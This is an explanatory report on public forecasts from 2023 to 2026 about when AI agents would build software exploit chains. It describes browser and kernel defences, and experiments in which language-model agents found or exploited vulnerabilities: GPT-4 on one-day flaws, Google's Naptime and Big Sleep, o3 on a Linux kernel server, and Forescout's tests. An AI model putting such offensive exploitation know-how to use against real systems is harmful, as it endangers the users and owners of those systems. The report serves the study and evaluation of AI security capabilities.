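# When exploit developers expected AI to build exploit chains: public forecasts from 2023 to 2026

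## What an exploit chain is and how to read a forecast about one

An exploit chain is a series of software attacks in which each one crosses a security boundary that the previous one could not. Attackers use chains against well-defended software, such as browsers and phones, because a single flaw is seldom enough to get what they want. Only a small number of specialists have traditionally built them. Since 2023, these specialists, academics, security companies and AI company staff have publicly debated when a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) would build chains without human help. They sometimes use the same words for different feats, so their forecasts are hard to compare without knowing what building a chain involves.

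### From a bug to a chain

A vulnerability, also called a security bug, is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) contrasts it with an ordinary bug that merely freezes a window. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should forbid, such as reading private data. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it, and an N-day if it is publicly known but some machines still lack the fix. N-days matter for Chrome because its source code is open, so attackers can study a fix and work back to the bug before the fix reaches users.

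Most of the work in developing an exploit comes after finding the bug. A researcher usually starts with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug and often does no more than crash the program. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach the bug, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

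The attacker next needs an exploit primitive, a limited power gained from the vulnerability, such as reading memory that should be off limits or changing a value there. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that one bug often yields only one primitive, and gives an example from the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the whole machine. Operating systems shuffle where the kernel keeps its code and data in memory. This is a mitigation, a defense that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. An attacker who can write to kernel memory but can't read it doesn't know where to write. A second bug that allows reading reveals the layout, so the attacker can then write to the right place.

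Carlini and colleagues call this chaining, but both bugs serve to cross one boundary, the one between an ordinary user's programs and the kernel. A browser chain crosses several, and each crossing may need more than one primitive. A full chain runs from the attacker's starting point, such as a web page, through every protective layer to the final goal. Someone who predicts that a model will combine two kernel bugs is predicting much less than someone who predicts a full chain, even if both say "chain".

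### The layers of a browser

When a browser loads a web page, its JavaScript engine runs code written by a stranger, which makes the engine a good place for attackers to start. Chrome's engine is called V8. The V8 team reports that every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that draws a page and runs its code. Bugs in V8 accounted for 60 percent of those exploits.

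Such bugs are hard to rule out. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and if the translator wrongly leaves out a safety check, the resulting code will corrupt memory. Rewriting the engine in a safer programming language would not prevent this, because the fault is in the translator's logic. The V8 team therefore built a sandbox inside the process. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. V8's sandbox confines the engine's objects to a reserved region of memory and removes the direct pointers that lead out of it. An attacker who controls everything in that region still needs another vulnerability to affect the rest of the process. When Google began paying outsiders for bugs in this sandbox in 2024, the V8 team cautioned that it still had problems to fix before the sandbox would be a strong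 boundary.

The process sandbox is another barrier, and it surrounds the whole renderer. Barth, Jackson and Reis write in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that most browsers ran as a single block, so an attacker with one working exploit could steal the user's files or install malware. To prevent this, Chromium, the open-source project underneath Chrome, split the browser into a privileged part and renderers with very few rights. According to the Chromium project's design document, the privileged process checks a renderer's requests against a policy and carries out only what the policy allows. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar design for Firefox.

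The kernel is the last target. The process sandbox depends on the operating system to enforce its restrictions, and the Chromium document says that a bug in the operating system could let malicious code get around them. An attacker can therefore use a kernel bug to escape the sandbox or, if already out, to move closer to controlling the machine.

GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes how a researcher at the company's Security Lab combined three bugs to attack an Android phone. One in Chrome's audio code gave the attacker control of a renderer, one in its payment code let the attacker escape the process sandbox, and one in a Qualcomm graphics driver gave control of the phone's kernel. The victim only had to visit a malicious page. Without the payment bug, the attacker would have controlled little beyond the renderer.

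Some chains need fewer than three bugs. In January 2026, Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, described an attack on the Pixel 9 phone that went from an incoming audio message to the kernel with two bugs and required no action from the phone's owner. The team thought this was remarkably few. It noted that attackers typically need longer chains on other platforms because the sandboxes there work better, and it suggested that Android restrict its media decoders more tightly.

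### Why chains were specialist work

Someone who knows how to exploit a JavaScript compiler doesn't necessarily know how a graphics driver manages memory. Much of this knowledge is also dull to learn. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, recalls elite exploit developers who had learned exactly how font libraries arrange their data, only because attackers can feed input to font code. Few people were willing and able to do this, and they aimed at valuable targets such as browsers. Ptacek argues that this "scarcity of elite attention" had protected everything else, alongside the engineered defences.

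In Project Zero's account of the Pixel 9 attack, preparation and exploitation took much longer than finding the bugs. Its researchers found one bug in under two days, after roughly three weeks of preparation. They found the other in under a day, after about four weeks of work on an analysis tool that helped with it. Exploiting the audio bug then took eight person-weeks, and a basic exploit for the driver bug took three weeks.

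Estimates for Chrome are higher. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) includes an estimate from XBOW, a security company that builds AI hacking agents, that a full chain took a team of four around six to nine months before language models, or 24 to 36 person-months. This is the company's own estimate, and a high starting figure makes its later speed look better. Apple estimates that the spyware chains attackers use against iPhones cost millions of dollars.

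Yet the GitHub researcher built the whole 2021 chain alone from published research, and needed nothing special except time to concentrate. In May 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) reported that a kernel exploit for the Pixel 10 had taken less than a day, because the bug gave access to the kernel's memory at a fixed location. The effort depends at least as much on the bug as on the person's skill, so "work that used to take experts months" is an unreliable measure of a model's ability.

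### Who makes the forecasts

The newsletter Industry of Anonymity divides people in the wider argument over AI into "hype merchants" and sceptics. It counts AI companies and their advocates as hype merchants, along with independent people who are sincerely impressed by the technology. Where someone works is therefore a poor guide to what they will predict, though a better one to what they stand to gain.

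Independent exploit developers know the work best, and automation threatens their income most directly. TechRadar reports that Google paid 747 researchers a total of $17.1 million in bug rewards in 2025, an average of about $23,000 each. In 2026 Google lowered its rewards for individual Chrome bugs, but SecurityWeek reports that a full chain still earns up to $250,000. A developer who says that models will remain unable to build chains is also defending the price of a rare skill. Others make money from the opposite view. Zero Day Engineering, for example, sells a training course, *Chrome Full Chain Exploit Engineering*, that uses AI tools throughout.

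Academics have less to sell, though a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gets more attention if the ability it measures seems important. They also aren't always independent of industry. Cheng and colleagues describe two benchmarks for exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, developed ExploitBench. Several universities and a research institute produced ExploitGym, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

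Security firms profit when people worry about attacks. Those whose products run on AI also benefit when people expect fast progress in AI, while those that sell human testing benefit when their customers expect slow progress.

Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else, which helps them make forecasts, but they also work for the companies selling those models. After Anthropic presented its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 as a leap in hacking ability, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). A commercial motive is a reason to want a forecast that people without that motive can check, though it is not evidence against the forecast.

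### Four things that make a forecast checkable

For a claim about exploit chains, that form has to fix the target, the defences switched on, the human help allowed and the date.

**The target** includes the software, its version and the points where the chain begins and ends. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accept bugs from the Stable, Beta and Dev releases, though most people use Stable. Part of GitHub's chain relied on a bug that existed only in Beta, so the chain would satisfy a forecast about Chrome that counts Beta but not one limited to Stable. End points vary too. GitHub's chain ended in the kernel, while Google's full-chain reward, as TechRadar describes it, is for exploits of the browser process, which is outside the sandbox but not in the kernel.

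**The defences** can change the difficulty by a month or more. Two mitigations that should have protected the Pixel 9 turned out to be absent or ineffective. Project Zero estimated that, had they worked, one would have added at least a person-month to developing the audio exploit and the other about six weeks to developing the driver exploit. The team said it might not have bothered with the driver exploit in that case. Pixel phones since the Pixel 8 also have hardware for detecting memory corruption, but it is active only if the user chooses a special protection mode. "A fully protected phone" could therefore mean the phone as sold or the phone with every option on. Benchmarks also differ in which defences they enable. ExploitGym's standard setting turns mitigations off and allows two hours per task.

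**Human help** is the condition that forecasters most easily leave vague. The systems in question are agents, language models that use tools, see the results and continue over many steps. Carlini and colleagues count a result as fully autonomous if no human took part after the initial request to find the bug. That standard is clear, and "unaided" describes it fairly. ExploitBench instead gives the model a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes the bug, so the model doesn't have to find the bug itself. People can also help later, as XBOW's researchers did when they decided which components to join in the Chrome chain that their agents built in August 2026. An automatic verifier, a test that shows the agent whether its exploit worked, is also help, though it needs no person present during the run.

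**The date** in a forecast should be a specific day, tied to an event that must happen by then. In an essay published in March 2026, Ptacek predicted that agents would produce full chains "soon", which sets no deadline. Even with a precise deadline, people may dispute whether it was met, because researchers often withhold an exploit until the maker has fixed the bugs. Project Zero reported the audio bug to Dolby, which makes the decoder, on June 26, 2025, and Pixel phones received the fix on January 5, 2026. A model could therefore build a chain before a deadline, and the public might not learn of it until half a year later.

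The invented forecast "AI will soon write full chains" is too vague to be proven false. If no chain appears this year, a supporter can say that next year is still soon. If one appears but a team of experts helped build it, the supporter can say that AI wrote the code. If the experiment ran with the process sandbox off, the supporter can still call the chain full.

Fixing the target replaces "full chains" with a chain against the Stable version of Chrome on a current Windows computer, from a visit to a web page to control of the kernel, through zero-days only. For the defences, it is enough to require every protection that Chrome and Windows switch on by default. "AI will write" becomes a single agent that receives one instruction, the source code and a verifier, while no person supplies a bug, gives a hint or joins the parts. "Soon" becomes December 31, 2027, and since secret successes cannot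 settle a public bet, the event is confirmation by an outside party that has reproduced the attack. The forecast now reads:

> By December 31, 2027, an outside party will have publicly confirmed that an AI agent, given one instruction and no further help, found previously unknown vulnerabilities and built them into an exploit chain that leads from a web page to control of the Windows kernel. The party will also have confirmed that the chain worked against the Stable version of Chrome at the time, with all default defences on.

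If there is no such confirmation before January 1, 2028, the forecaster was wrong. A chain that stops in the browser process would not count because it doesn't reach the required target, and one for which a researcher picked the bugs would not count because a human helped. Because the forecast requires confirmation, it would fail even if an agent succeeded in secret in 2027.

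## 2023 and 2024: why specialists doubted the first demonstrations

In 2023 and 2024, almost nobody predicted the year by which a language model would build an exploit chain. Security specialists were still arguing over whether models could find bugs reliably or exploit simple ones. None of the practitioners whose statements follow named a year. Most judged the models of the day, and some added a guess about the next ones.

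### Early trials

Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Anley (2023), writing for the security consultancy NCC Group, advised against using it to check code for security flaws. Anley said in *Security Code Review With ChatGPT* that it "doesn't really work", although people might be fooled into thinking it did.

Trail of Bits, another security firm, gave more detailed reasons a month later in *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023). Its staff had spent four months building a tool around Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to help audit smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. They reported good results on small examples and poor ones on longer code. The tool caught a type of arithmetic error in 10 of 11 small tests, with one false alarm. On five further contracts it reported 12 errors, half of them false. Comments and variable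 names easily misled Codex, and it could describe a well-known attack but not recognise it in code.

Trail of Bits also gave Codex a test it sometimes used in hiring. Codex failed. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released days earlier, did better but also failed. The firm expected models to improve quickly and thought the next generation might be capable assistants for auditors. It also admitted that it could have been one or two prompts away from making the tool work, so its trial may have understated what the models could do.

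That July, Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, spoke to a technology committee that advises the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, Guido (2023) said that models could already find and trigger bugs and write scripts to launch exploits. In the firm's experience, they could also help a mid-level practitioner work at an expert's level. But he thought they were poor at problems that require mastery and correctness, such as finding and exploiting an iPhone zero-day. Of these 2023 statements, this one comes closest to addressing exploit chains. Guido was judging current models and did not say how long his judgement would hold.

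In 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch bugs. Shortly afterwards, Dave Aitel (2023), who runs the security mailing list Dailydave, told entrants in *DARPA AI Challenge!* that they were building for future models, not the ones available. Aitel's own tool could find and patch practically any example bug from public collections. Real codebases were harder, because the leading models became much worse at following instructions once the input reached even an eighth of their supposed limit. Aitel also thought that finding bugs at that scale took intuition, not just mechanically tracing data through a program.

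In *AI Code Generation and Cyber Security Retrospective* (September 2023), the security researcher Chris Rohlf looked back at predictions from 2021. He found that AI had not yet given attackers a greater advantage and still held more promise for defenders, but added that this "may not always be true".

Others thought the change had already happened. The abstract of *Race Against the Machine*, a 2023 BSidesAugusta talk, claimed that models had cut the time needed to exploit known vulnerabilities from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The most disputed experiment of 2024 also concerned known vulnerabilities.

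### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and two other computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit flaws in real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they tested it on 15 N-days, which they call one-days. They took 14 from the CVE database, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and one from an academic study. All were in open-source software that the researchers could set up themselves.

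Most of the flaws were in websites and web applications. Several allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. One flaw was in a Python package. Another was in runc, a tool for running software in isolated containers, and let an attacker break out of the container. The agent took only 91 lines of code and gave GPT-4 a browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search.

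With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 87 percent. The researchers counted a vulnerability as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked, and 40 percent of individual attempts succeeded. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, and two open-source scanners exploited none, though the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the vulnerabilities. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one vulnerability, or 7 percent.

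Fang and colleagues suggested that this might be an "emergent capability", one that appears abruptly as models get more powerful, but said the idea needed more investigation. They also concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, though one of their results fits this badly. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them. The descriptions must therefore have helped it exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them, either directly or by leading it to something useful online.

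The experiment was also far removed from building exploit chains. None of the 15 flaws involved memory corruption, so the agent never had to turn a primitive into an exploit or bypass memory protections. In their cost comparison, Fang and colleagues assumed that a human expert would need 30 minutes per vulnerability, whereas XBOW estimated at least 24 person-months for a full Chrome chain.

Some people nevertheless predicted large effects, without saying when. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the entrepreneur and hacker Robert Grossman as predicting that language models would start to become sophisticated hackers' tool of choice. Daniel Kang, one of the paper's authors, expected agents to let unskilled attackers exploit vulnerabilities, according to TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*. (The headline is wrong, since all the flaws were publicly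 known.)

### Rohlf's two rebuttals

In February, Rohlf had already criticised an earlier paper by the same group, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities on test websites. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, objected that the group had not compared the agent with existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, which find and exploit the same kinds of flaws without AI by trying many inputs. The paper also did not describe the test sites, so readers could not tell how hard the tasks were.

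The group had then tried the agent on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, and it found one cross-site scripting flaw. Rohlf called that flaw unexploitable, but in the passage Rohlf quotes, the group wrote only that it saw no concrete harm because the site held no personal information. Still, finding one flaw across about 50 such sites is a weak result.

In the April rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) first questions the choice of flaws. Researchers report thousands of vulnerabilities each year, and Fang and colleagues kept 15 that they could reproduce. Rebuilding old software with undocumented settings is a difficult part of exploit development, so Rohlf suspected that this filter had favoured easy cases. Most of the 15 were familiar types of web flaw.

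Rohlf's main argument was that the agent could look up exploits online. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities, all linked from the US National Vulnerability Database and most only a few lines long. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that GPT-4 could not have memorised most of the flaws, because they became public after its training data ended. But an agent with web search could still find the exploits. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material.

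This probably explains many of the successes, though perhaps not all. The agent exploited 13 vulnerabilities and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so at least two successes involved flaws for which he had found none. Rohlf proposed a fairer test, giving the model the description but no web search, and tried a version of it. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. This was one informal trial, and a human expert would also have needed to find the missing detail, for instance by studying the software.

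Rohlf also looked at the two vulnerabilities the agent had failed to exploit. Fang and colleagues thought a description in Chinese might have confused the agent in one case and blamed a complicated web interface in the other. Rohlf found that GPT-4 could explain the Chinese text well, and thought a better browser connection would solve the other problem. Rohlf meant this as criticism of the research, but if Rohlf is right, the agent could have achieved better results with the same model.

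The last complaint was that Fang and colleagues had not published the agent's code, prompts or output, or said whether the agent could read the vulnerable software's source code. They explained that OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts, which they offered to share on request. Rohlf replied that publication would have put nobody at risk, and that without it nobody could verify the claims.

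Most of these objections apply only to this experiment, and researchers could answer them by choosing harder flaws, disabling web search and publishing the logs. Later evidence at least involved harder targets. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox patches.

Two of Rohlf's arguments would apply to any model. The first is that people should not confuse "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". If older tools can already automate an attack, an agent that performs it adds little. The second is that a good defence doesn't depend on knowing which exploit or tool the attacker uses, so automating known attacks doesn't change the balance between attackers and defenders. Both arguments work well for common web flaws but much less well for exploit chains, which no ordinary tool could build and whose cost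 had protected potential targets.

In the April piece, Rohlf wrote that there was "still little evidence" that agents could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. Rohlf was assessing the models of that time and never said that models would always fail.

Other specialists agreed. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper offered "no real evidence" and didn't explain how the agent carried out an exploit. Arun Koshy shared the rebuttal with the Dailydave mailing list in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf* (2024). When another member worried that exploits would appear faster than people could patch software, Koshy treated that as a separate issue and compared the state of AI to the era of the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937.

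Specialists had some reason to be wary of big claims. In March 2024, according to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton said the company's newest model could identify complex vulnerabilities of the kind that advanced hacking groups use. He had to back down because the screenshot offered as proof showed a false alarm and a useless patch.

### Project Naptime and the problem of weak tests

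In June 2024, Google Project Zero argued that a badly designed test could also make models look worse than they were. Meta had recently published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding and exploiting memory bugs. The models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) pointed out that the models received an entire source file and had to answer straight away, with no room for reasoning, which is not how human researchers work.

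Glazunov and Brand had built Project Naptime, a framework that let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also had a verifier and allowed several separate attempts. In one set of tests, the model had to exploit a simple memory overflow to make a program print a score it should never produce. Meta had recorded a result of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo on these tests. With Naptime, the same model reached 0.71 on a single attempt and a perfect 1.00 with ten.

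On a harder set, where the model only had to crash the program, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with 20 attempts. The team then noticed that some of these programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Glazunov and Brand called what the models did "admittedly rather basic" vulnerability research, and said that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools would matter in a researcher's daily work. Each benchmark program contained a bug, and the model always reached it in the same way. In real research, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker can control in a large system. But Glazunov and Brand also warned that testers might overlook a breakthrough if they denied models the tools and repeated attempts that human experts rely on.

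A 2024 follow-up to the Illinois papers illustrates the same problem. Its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, attributes the poor record of single agents on zero-days to difficulty exploring many possibilities and planning far ahead. The researchers report that a team of agents could exploit real zero-days. If so, the 7 percent in the April paper was partly a result of the agent's design.

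### Finding bugs and exploiting them

By the second half of 2024, evidence that AI could find bugs was improving faster than evidence that it could exploit them. In an August conference keynote, *AI and White Hat Hacking*, Perri Adams (2024), who had created DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, asked whether AI would produce proof-of-concept exploits at will or only help with narrow subproblems, and said it was too soon to answer. The DARPA contest would not settle the question because it left exploit writing largely untested. Its seven finalists were to compete on detecting and patching vulnerabilities, as Trail of Bits' *Inside DEF CON* (2024) explains.

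Alisa Esage, founder of the training company Zero Day Engineering, offered a reason why AI's skills at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities might develop separately. In the VXCON keynote *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI*, Esage (2024) argued that language models are "natively great" at finding vulnerabilities because the work depends mainly on recognising patterns, which they are built to do. Esage thought exploit development required abstract thinking, a fixed goal and constant adjustment to what the program does. Esage said models were "not so great" at non-trivial exploit development and would need "another leap in AI evolution" before they could reason abstractly enough.

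Building a full chain is non-trivial exploit development, so this is in effect a forecast about chains, though it gives a condition rather than a date. Part of the argument was already out of date, because Naptime's debugger and verifier gave a model the kind of constant feedback that Esage described. Models still needed better reasoning. In 2025, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described a "leap forward" in reasoning about code after OpenAI's o3 found a Linux kernel zero-day, though this was again a discovery, not an exploit.

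Esage took AI's long-term potential seriously. The keynote includes an "ultra long term projection" in which models write most code and other models look for its bugs, in a loop. The remaining vulnerabilities become so deep and subtle that people can't always follow them, and zero-day research shrinks to a narrow field that may demand superhuman ability. Yet Esage told the audience that hacking was the one job AI would enrich rather than eliminate, and recommended that they focus on difficult exploit development.

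Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project between Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that the Big Sleep agent had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

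The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed. It produced an input that crashed a test version of the program. The researchers judged that an attacker could probably exploit the flaw, but did not report a working exploit.

Fuzzing, the standard automated method of feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs, had missed the bug, and it still found nothing when the team tried it again for 150 hours of processor time. The team still called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer written for a specific target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

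At about the same time, Aitel (2024) wrote to Dailydave in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* to praise a talk by Marcello Salvati and Dan McInerney about a tool that finds real vulnerabilities in Python applications from their source code. The speakers advised giving models narrow tasks and small, relevant pieces of code. They also reported that models could understand complex, multi-step vulnerabilities that traditional analysis tools might miss. Aitel added that the wording of the prompt mattered less with larger models, which implies that some of this careful handling would become unnecessary.

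Aitel saw finding vulnerabilities as a test of whether a person or model understands code. His post is favourable about models' ability to do this but makes no prediction about exploits or chains. The "steps" in a multi-step vulnerability lie along a path through one application, whereas a browser chain has to cross separate boundaries. Schneier was less favourable in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, writing that AIs weren't very good at finding vulnerabilities yet but were getting better.

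### What a practitioner could reasonably believe in December 2024

A well-informed practitioner could accept that agents had exploited simple web flaws when given a public description and, often, a public exploit to copy. With good tools, models could also solve small memory-corruption exercises, and one had found a real memory bug after researchers pointed it to recent code changes. But none of these demonstrations included a working exploit for a browser or kernel with its usual mitigations on, let alone a full chain.

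It was therefore reasonable to doubt that an agent would build a full chain unaided in 2025. Chains are especially demanding because every part has to work. In the Illinois experiment, GPT-4 succeeded on 40 percent of individual attempts. An agent with that success rate on each part of a three-part chain would complete the chain about 6 percent of the time. The flaws in a real chain are also far harder to exploit than the ones in that experiment.

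The same arithmetic shows why it would have been a mistake to rule out chains for long. If the agent could check each part and try it up to five times, and succeeded at the 87 percent rate that GPT-4 achieved with five attempts, it would complete the imaginary chain about 65 percent of the time. An agent that could recognise when it had succeeded at each part could therefore complete a chain even if many of its attempts failed.

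Nobody knew when models would have that chance against a modern browser. Trail of Bits had seen GPT-4 improve on Codex in the same hiring test, and Naptime had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.05 to 0.71 by changing only how the model approached the task. The leap in reasoning that Esage said was missing could have been one model generation away or many. A sensible forecast would have put an unaided full chain after 2025, with a wide range of possible dates and a real chance that it would happen within a few years. Exploit writing was the ability to watch, since a model that could only find bugs would still leave most of a chain to human specialists.

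## 2025: models find real kernel bugs

On May 22, 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan announced that OpenAI's o3 model had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel. Many exploit chains end in the kernel, so a model that finds kernel bugs could in principle supply part of a chain. But o3 had not written an exploit for the bug. For the rest of 2025, forecasters disagreed about how soon a model could do that too, and people with a background in exploit development were among the more doubtful.

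### One hundred runs on a known bug

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, as a break from developing tools based on language models. When o3 came out, he used the bugs he had already found as a quick test.

One of them, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the code that handles logins, meaning that the program frees a piece of memory and later uses it, when it may hold something else. Heelan considered the bug neither trivial nor very hard. He could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes, but finding it required noticing that ksmbd could free a user's record without replacing it and that other code could still reach the record afterwards.

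Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and no tools, so it could read the code but not run it. The code included the login handler, the functions it called up to three levels deep, and the parts that receive and sort incoming requests. He wanted a rule for choosing code that an automated system could apply to any command, but he set the depth at three because this bug required it. A system that didn't know about the bug would have had to guess the depth. He also told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, explained how ksmbd works, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He compared this advice to a prayer and had not measured whether it helped.

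In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised false alarms 28 times. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan called o3 a two- to threefold improvement on Sonnet 3.7, though a difference of five runs in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

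A low hit rate matters less when a researcher can repeat the run. At 8 percent per run, 28 runs give about a 90 percent chance of at least one correct report. They would also produce around eight false alarms, and o3 had no verifier to distinguish these from correct reports, so a person would have to check every report.

Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the login bug in only one of these runs. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. When a user logs off, ksmbd frees the user's record, even though a second connection to the same session may still be using it. To find this bug, o3 had to reason about two connections acting at the same time. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a bug of this kind.

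He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, written in April 2026, describes a similar problem in 2025. People typically asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, which sometimes worked very well but mostly produced "AI slop".

Heelan also learned from o3's report that his own proposed fix for the login bug was inadequate. It cleared the pointer to the user's record just after freeing the record, but a second connection could use the record in between. He went back to o3's reports on the login bug and found that some made the same mistake, while others avoided it. In theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help, but he doubted that he would have read every report closely enough, given the number of false alarms.

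Heelan wrote that his expectations of AI's usefulness shifted as he read the report on the new bug. He thought o3 had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, any problem that fitted into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. He said that even if models never improved again, everyone in vulnerability research should work out which parts of the job they could help with. But he told expert vulnerability researchers and exploit developers that "the machines aren't about to replace you", and expected models to make them much more efficient instead, without saying how long that would last.

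### Why the bug was not yet an attack

According to o3's report, the flaw led to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context", meaning that an attacker could run any code with the kernel's powers. The experiment did not test this claim. o3 could not run code, and Heelan did not report an exploit or even an input that crashed the kernel. To exploit the bug, an attacker would have to make two requests overlap at the right moment, control what replaced the freed record, and get past the kernel's mitigations.

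Researchers at the security company Doyensec attacked the same server that year. Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) recounts that they had reported many ksmbd bugs and had to choose which to exploit. They experimented with several use-after-free bugs, but many depended on precise timing, as CVE-2025-37899 does, so they postponed those in favour of more predictable ones. They eventually chose a flaw that let them write past the end of a block of memory. The exploit let someone with an ordinary account on an Ubuntu machine take full control of it, although it sometimes needed several attempts and could crash the machine.

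An attack from another computer would have been considerably harder. Doyensec would have needed an additional bug that revealed the layout of the kernel's memory, and its researchers knew of no suitable one from the previous year. In September 2025, Red Hot Cyber's *Critical Linux Vulnerability* (2025) described how another human researcher had attacked ksmbd remotely by combining two known vulnerabilities, without the victim having to do anything.

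That attack is only loosely a chain, because it used both bugs to get from the network into the kernel. A flaw in an optional file-sharing server would also be of little use against a browser's renderer or process sandbox. CVE-2025-37899 was therefore at most one part of an attack on ksmbd, and someone still had to write the exploit.

### Forescout's tests, a year apart

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested AI models' ability to write exploits. It said it examined more than 50 models: 17 commercial, 16 open-source and 23 that criminals promoted on underground forums and messaging channels. Twelve of the underground models were abandoned or available only to subscribers, which left 44 that Forescout could test properly.

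Each model received up to four tasks. Two were to find a flaw in roughly 350 lines of code, and the others were to write an exploit for a very small program from a hacking practice website. In 2025, a researcher ran the commands and told the model what happened. In 2026, Forescout repeated the tasks with eight new models acting as agents that could run commands themselves.

| Task | Failure rate in 2025 | Failures in 2026 |
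|---|---|---|
| Finding a buffer overflow | 48% | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a null-pointer bug | 55% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing the simpler exploit | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Writing the harder exploit | 93% | 6 of 8 |

Forescout later said that 55 percent of the models in its 2025 tests failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent at exploit development. Both figures are for the harder task of each type. The 93 percent includes models that never attempted the harder exploit, because Forescout let a model try it only after it had solved the simpler one. The failure rate on the simpler exploit was 66 percent, so about 15 of the 44 models solved it. Three of those, or roughly one in five, also solved the harder one.

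Even these three needed a lot of help from the researchers, who interpreted error messages, rewrote the models' debugging code and steered them away from methods that could not work. Forescout concluded that "we are still far from" models that write fully functional exploits on their own. Its test imitated an opportunistic attacker who puts little effort into prompts, so an expert might have got more out of the same models. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, an academic test from May 2025, none of the models wrote a working exploit for exercises whose code the researchers had restructured, though GPT-4o made only minor errors.

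Forescout did not expect this to last. Tasks that were difficult in February had become more feasible by April with the newest models, and Forescout thought agents would further reduce the user's workload. It wrote that the age of "vibe hacking", in which people hack by describing what they want to an AI, was approaching, but gave no date.

Forescout's repeat supported this for small exercises. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-source model, solved all four tasks without human help. The two years' percentages are not strictly comparable, because in 2026 Forescout chose updated versions of the previous year's best performers and other models with good benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit tasks, so its failures don't show that it lacked the skill.

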